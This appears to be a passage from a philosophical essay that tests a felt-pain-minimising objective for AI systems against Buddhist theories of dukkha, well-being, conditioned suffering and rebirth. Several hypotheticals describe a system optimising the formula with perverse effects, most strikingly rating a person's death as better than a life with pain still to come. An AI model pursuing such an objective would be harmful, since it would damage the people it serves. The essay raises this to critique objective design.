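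But the third noble truth is the cessation of dukkha, and dukkha includes the aggregates subject to clinging as well as pains such as toothache. A perfect painkiller would bring the gardener's score from 1,460 down to 0. She would then be in the librarian's position, with her craving unchanged, and if cessation means the end of all three forms, she would be only part of the way there. Cessation also differs from reduction. According to the formula, a system that halves someone's pain has done half its job, but it is less clear that getting halfway to cessation is worth half as much as reaching it.

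Harris approaches the question through theories of well-being, which are accounts of what ultimately makes a life go well for the person living it. In mental state theories, it is having certain experiences, such as pleasure. In desire theories, it is getting what one wants. In objective list theories, it is having things, such as friendship and knowledge, that are good for people whether or not they want them.

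Harris argues that Buddhist texts don't choose between these theories, because they don't clearly separate what is good in itself from what is good for its effects. For example, Buddhists praise compassion, but they could value it for its own sake or because it helps to end suffering. What the three forms of dukkha do is limit what any acceptable theory can contain:

- A mental state theory would have to leave out pleasures mixed with craving. What remains is something like the ease that King Bhaddiya found after he gave up his throne.
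- A desire theory couldn't count whatever people happen to want, since they are badly mistaken about what will satisfy them. It could count what they would want if they fully understood this. Even the Buddha can want to go out for alms, as long as he doesn't crave the result.
- An objective list would consist mainly of the virtues that lead to liberation. Careers and family life would be hard to keep on it.

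Harris gives the example of a stressful, unpleasant job whose high salary lets someone care for their children and give to charity. On the Buddhist analysis, these benefits make matters worse because they make the person less likely to leave. If an AI system removed the stress but left the salary, the result would be a complete success by the formula, but the person would have even less reason to leave.

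This is a good argument that Buddhists would reject many ordinary goals. It is less persuasive as an argument against counting only pain, because many of the things wrong with those goals are themselves painful. A parent gets angry when a child disobeys, or envies another parent whose child does better at school. If anger and envy are what is wrong with attachment to one's children, a long enough record of felt pain would include them.

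In *Pleasure, Desire, and Welfare in Buddhist and Hindu Texts*, Framarin and Harris (2021) accept that Buddhists could be hedonists, who hold that only pleasure is good in itself and only pain is bad in itself. A Buddhist hedonist could count only certain pleasures as good, such as the joy of giving or of deep meditation, or could hold that every pleasure is good in itself but many should be avoided because they stimulate craving. Framarin and Harris conclude that much of the Buddhist tradition is compatible with hedonism but not committed to it.

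### Hidalgo's argument for hedonism

In *An Abhidharmic Theory of Welfare*, Hidalgo argues that one Buddhist tradition, Abhidharma, is committed to hedonism. Abhidharma is the early project of turning the Buddha's teaching into a system, and Vasubandhu's commentary is one of its main texts. Hidalgo argues in five steps that ancient Buddhists' views about what exists lead to hedonism, though he doesn't claim that they were hedonists themselves.

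For Vasubandhu, only dharmas ultimately exist. His test is whether something is still the same thing after being taken apart, physically or mentally. A pitcher is no longer a pitcher once it breaks, and water is no longer water once the mind separates it into its properties. A patch of red or a pleasant feeling passes the test because it has no parts to separate. People fail it, so they exist only "conventionally", meaning that "person" is a useful way of talking about many dharmas at once.

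**2. Whatever is good in itself must ultimately exist.** Hidalgo argues that the alternative is circular. On his account, a statement is conventionally true if accepting it reliably leads to successful practice. "My car's engine light is on" qualifies because it helps a mechanic fix the car. "Evil spirits cause disease" doesn't, because people who believe it spend money on rites instead of vaccines. But "successful" here means that people end up better off, so anyone who says it is conventionally true that friendship is good in itself must already know what being better off consists in.

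**3. So whatever is good in itself must be a dharma.** This rules out most other candidates. A desire involves a person, a proposition and a relation between them, and friendship needs at least two people. Knowledge and virtue are complex states too.

**4. Pleasant feeling is the only plausible candidate.** Hidalgo considers other dharmas that occur in every experience, such as attention, perception and volition, and finds none of them good on its own. Volition, for instance, organises the mind around a goal, so its value depends on the goal. Pleasure is different. If an evildoer put a device in someone's brain that blocked all pleasure but left them able to work, learn and look after their children, nearly everyone would agree that the device was terrible for that person. Hidalgo admits that he has no conclusive argument for this step.

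**5. So pleasure is the only thing that is good in itself.** The value of a life is also a simple sum. Some philosophers think a life that improves is better than one that declines, even if both contain the same amount of pleasure. That view gives value to the shape of the whole life, but according to Abhidharma, wholes don't exist.

The last point unexpectedly supports the felt-pain formula. On this view, there is nothing to evaluate except moments, so adding them up is less crude than it may look.

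The second step can be challenged because it depends on a particular account of conventional truth. In *Conventionalising rebirth*, Finnigan describes another account, held by the Madhyamaka philosopher Candrakīrti, in which conventional reality is whatever the world accepts without analysing it. Being better off isn't part of that definition, so the circularity doesn't arise. Hidalgo acknowledges in a note that Buddhists have other accounts but doesn't compare them.

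Hidalgo also defends hedonism against the experience machine, a thought experiment by the philosopher Robert Nozick. The machine would give people any experiences they liked while they floated in a tank. Nozick thought most people would refuse it because they want to do things and be a certain kind of person, not merely feel as if they do and are. Hidalgo replies that these desires assume a lasting self that people don't have, so nobody can satisfy them outside the machine either. People could also discover that they have no such self by meditating and reasoning in the machine.

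This reply leaves a problem for anyone who wants a system to end dukkha, because people in the tank could seek insight but would have little reason to, like the gods in their painless heavens. The felt-pain formula would give them a perfect score whether or not they sought it.

### What would follow for suffering

Hidalgo writes mainly about what is good, so applying the argument to dukkha is an inference. If painful feeling is the only thing bad in itself, then the suffering of change is bad only because pleasure leads to craving and grief, and conditioned suffering is bad only because dormant tendencies eventually produce pain. An objective of reducing felt pain over a long enough period would then cover all three forms, without a separate term for the second or third.

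Hidalgo comes close to this view by arguing that pleasure is good in itself, and that the Buddha criticised it only for its effects in a mind that clings. Buddhaghosa counts only painful feeling as direct suffering, which is also consistent with it.

The philosopher Mark Siderits, whose work Finnigan discusses, offers further support. He reads Buddhists as holding that the badness of pain is an ultimate truth, and that even the idea of a person is useful because it helps reduce pain. Flossing, for example, is slightly unpleasant and brings no benefit that night, but people do it because they think of next year's toothache as "mine". A system that adds up the teacher's pain over a year relies on the same convention, since it treats the happy husband and the widower as one person.

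The weak point of the inference is its assumption that painful feeling is the only dharma that is bad in itself. Abhidharma authors also list greed and delusion as unwholesome dharmas. Both satisfy the condition in step 2, and the librarian may well have both. Hidalgo argues that "wholesome" needn't mean good in itself. For example, Abhidharma texts call fear of wrongdoing wholesome, but its value seems to lie in preventing harmful acts. By the same reasoning, greed and delusion might be bad only because of what they cause, but this doesn't show that they are. A Buddhist who thinks delusion is bad even if it never hurts can accept the first three steps and reject the inference.

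The formula also leaves out pleasure, which is half of what a hedonist values. If the teacher's marriage lasted 30 years at +6 a day, it gave him 65,700 points of pleasure against 720 points of grief, and a hedonist would say he was much better off for having married. The formula counts only the 720, so it rates him worse off than if he had stayed single and felt nothing in particular. Few people would want an AI system to act on the resulting advice to stay single, and Hidalgo's argument doesn't support it, though Śāntideva, who praised the life of a recluse at the foot of a tree, might have agreed with it.

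### Suffering as something a person experiences

Brady defends the view that suffering must be experienced, which seems to favour the felt-pain side, since nothing unpleasant is happening to the librarian. But the formula doesn't match his theory exactly, because he thinks suffering requires both an unpleasant feeling and a present desire for it to stop. He rejects theories that require only a feeling, because there doesn't seem to be one feeling that all cases of suffering share.

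This affects whether an awakened person with a broken leg is suffering. Under the formula, the pain is suffering, and Harris agrees because painful feeling is enough. But Baker, in *Is Buddhism without rebirth ‘nihilism with a happy face’?*, says painful suffering occurs when someone reacts to a painful sensation with aversion, which an awakened person wouldn't do. On Brady's theory, the answer depends on whether someone can want a pain to stop without craving its end. If the Buddha could want alms without craving them, he could presumably want a splinter out without craving that either.

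Jennifer Corns, one of Brady's opponents, defines suffering as significant disruption to a person's agency, whether or not it feels unpleasant. Tyler Tate and Robert Pearlman, also opponents, suggest that a billionaire who is driven by greed and seldom sees his family is probably suffering, even if he denies it. Their example sounds more like a Buddhist diagnosis than any other modern example Brady discusses.

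Brady's objection about virtuous suffering rests on two examples, pain and remorse. The pain of a burn makes people protect the injury better than merely seeing the damage would. The researcher Paul Brand tried to build a system that warned people of injury without hurting them, but it didn't work. Remorse similarly moves people to apologise more reliably than the bare belief that they did wrong, which is easier to rationalise away. Pain and remorse of this kind are clearly suffering, but they are also part of agency working well, so suffering can't simply be disrupted agency.

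Corns replies that remorse does disrupt a person's agency, and sometimes should, until the person has put things right. Brady insists that fitting remorse *is* agency and doesn't interrupt it. Brady seems right about remorse that leads to an apology the next morning.

Even if Brady is right, his argument weakens the Buddhist view only to a limited extent, because it applies to theories that explain all suffering by one kind of harm, and dukkha has three forms. Brady also accepts that people use "suffer" for things nobody feels, as when a football team suffers a defeat. A Buddhist can therefore agree that the librarian, like the palm with the eyelash on it, isn't suffering in Brady's sense, and still call her calm dukkha.

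Brady's examples are a bigger problem for the felt-pain objective than for the Buddhists. Suppose a man has cheated his business partner and feels bad enough to score −5 for a week. A system could bring his score to zero by assuring him that everybody does it. A far-sighted system might leave his remorse alone if it predicted that relieving it would lead him to cheat again and later regret it, or if it also counted the partner's pain. But it would still count the remorse itself as bad, while Brady thinks that fitting remorse is good in itself.

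### Whether forecasts could stand in for conditioned suffering

A far-sighted system has to forecast how people will feel, so the librarian's score can rise above zero. Suppose her employer keeps threatening to fire its staff, as in Harris's comparison. If she has a 2% chance of losing her job each month, and losing it would cause her 300 points of distress, her expected pain is 6 points even in a month when nothing goes wrong. This is close to Tsongkhapa's description of sufferings "on the verge of arising".

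But the system could bring those 6 points down to zero by finding her a permanent contract, and she would still panic as easily as before. Expected pain depends on what is likely to happen to people as well as on how they would take it. An awakened woman of 80 with a bad hip might have a higher forecast than a vain and healthy athlete of 20. To isolate the dormant tendencies, the system would have to estimate how much pain each of them would feel in the same situations without craving, and subtract that from the forecast. The discourse on the two darts suggests that the pain felt without craving is roughly the first dart, but nobody has data on awakened people to estimate its size from.

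Better forecasting makes the problem worse. If the librarian keeps her job, never meets serious trouble, and dies in her sleep at 85, a system that could foresee all of this would give her a score of zero from the start. According to Asaṅga and Tsongkhapa, though, she has the dormant tendencies all along, just as a glass is fragile even if nobody ever drops it. Her score reflects her condition only while the system is unsure whether she will be lucky.

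A designer could deal with this by asking how she would feel across a standard set of events, such as an insult, an illness and the loss of her job, whether or not they were likely. The result would measure a tendency and no longer depend on luck. But it would no longer forecast felt pain, so a designer who adopted it would be conceding that something besides pain matters. And if conditioned suffering is simply the impermanence that the Buddha mentions in SN 36.11, no prediction about pain can measure it.

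### How rebirth changes the time span

Most Buddhists in history would have said that pain in future lives counts too. Suppose each life contains an average of 1,000 points of felt pain. Halving the pain in this life prevents 500 points. Ending craving, and with it rebirth, prevents 1,000 points for every life that would have followed, or 100,000 over the next hundred lives.

If rebirth happens, anyone trying to reduce felt pain over the long run would put nearly all their effort into awakening, and would value painkillers mainly for helping people to practise. The gods would matter too, because they eventually fall into painful lives. The two sides would then largely agree about what to do, although they would still disagree about why.

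A person who is reborn without end has an infinite total of suffering. Curing that person's toothache leaves the total infinite, so a system that compared only totals would count the cure as no improvement. To count the benefit, it would have to compare limited stretches of time or give later lives less weight.

If there is only one life, the two sides differ. Ending the librarian's craving when she is 80 prevents at most a few years of possible distress. If those years would have been calm anyway, it prevents none, and the formula gives no reason to end her craving.

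Many modern Buddhists are unsure whether rebirth happens. Finnigan discusses several who recommend behaving as if it did. In the *Apaṇṇaka Sutta*, an early discourse, the Buddha similarly argues that people who can't find out whether karma and rebirth are real should believe in them because the belief has better consequences. Finnigan defends, with some conditions, treating rebirth as a useful fiction, much as Siderits treats persons.

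A person who behaves as if rebirth were true can live more ethically and compassionately as a result. A system that adds up points would need to assign rebirth a probability. With the figures above, a 1% chance of a hundred more lives comes to 1,000 expected points, as much as all the pain in this life. The system's priorities would depend heavily on that 1%, and its designers could not determine by measurement whether they had set it too high.

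### The objection that death would end dukkha

The one-life view, that there is no rebirth, raises a harder objection. Jan Westerhoff, a scholar of Buddhist philosophy, presents it in a 2017 book chapter, which Lele quotes at length in *In defence of Buddhism without rebirth* (2017). Westerhoff says the goal of the Buddhist path is the complete and permanent end of dukkha. If the mind ends with the body, death achieves this for everyone, and nobody needs training in ethics, meditation or wisdom. Westerhoff finds this result unacceptable and concludes that Buddhism needs rebirth.

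One could reply that a death causes other people grief. Lele agrees that it usually does, but points out that the objection still holds if the goal is to end everyone's suffering, because if everyone died at once, nobody would be left to grieve.

The felt-pain formula has the same flaw. It adds nothing to the total after a person dies, so a system with no other goal would rate any death as better than a life with pain still to come. This is a decisive reason not to make this formula a system's only goal. A rule against harming people would block the result, but designers would have to add that rule separately, because nothing in the formula supports it.

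Westerhoff's solution is to defend rebirth by looking for compatible theories in cognitive science and the philosophy of mind. Lele compares this to creation science, whose supporters also start from a doctrine and then look for evidence. The best evidence for rebirth that Lele knows of comes from Ian Stevenson, who described his cases only as "suggestive of reincarnation". Lele adds that even if some people are reborn, Stevenson's work doesn't show that good deeds lead to better lives.

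In *beyond the removal of suffering* (2017), Lele rejects the assumption that ending dukkha is the only worthwhile goal. People can accept that family life is impermanent and unsatisfactory and still find it worth having. His later post *A Buddhist argument against rebirth* (2019) argues that Buddhists must accept either rebirth or goals other than reducing dukkha.

Westerhoff could object that a view that aims at more than ending suffering is no longer Buddhism. Lele answers in *beyond the removal of suffering* that most Buddhists have never been only Buddhists. Thai Buddhists, for example, decorated their most sacred temple with murals of the *Rāmāyana*, an epic that is not there only to help end suffering.

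Baker's reply stays closer to the Buddhist texts. He argues that dukkha can make an experience worse without making it bad overall, just as a single typo is a flaw in a masterpiece but doesn't ruin it. In his example, sunlight breaks through the clouds during a walk beside a lake, and the walker feels uplifted and grateful to be alive. Dukkha is present because the walker can't make the view last and may half wish that the birdsong were sweeter, but the experience is still worth having.

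Baker considers the reply that the walker is too deluded to judge. He points out that in the *Kālāma Sutta* the Buddha tells unawakened people to work out for themselves what leads to welfare and happiness. That advice would be useless if they had no reliable sense of what is good.

Baker also denies that dukkha must outweigh the good in every unawakened life. He grants that, in a Buddhist view, total human welfare may have been negative so far. But happiness, like everything else in experience, depends on causes, so with the right causes a whole life could be good on balance. Buddhists describe the gods as enjoying abundant happiness until their time in heaven ends.

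Lele's and Baker's replies both assume that something besides the absence of dukkha is good. Breyer's view is that only cessation is good in itself, so it can't use those replies and is the most exposed to Westerhoff's objection if there is no rebirth. Someone who holds this view could say that what is good is a living person's freedom from dukkha, and that the dead are not free of anything. This would answer the objection, but the good would then be a condition of a living mind, and the formula gives no way to tell that condition from one of the librarian's quiet afternoons.
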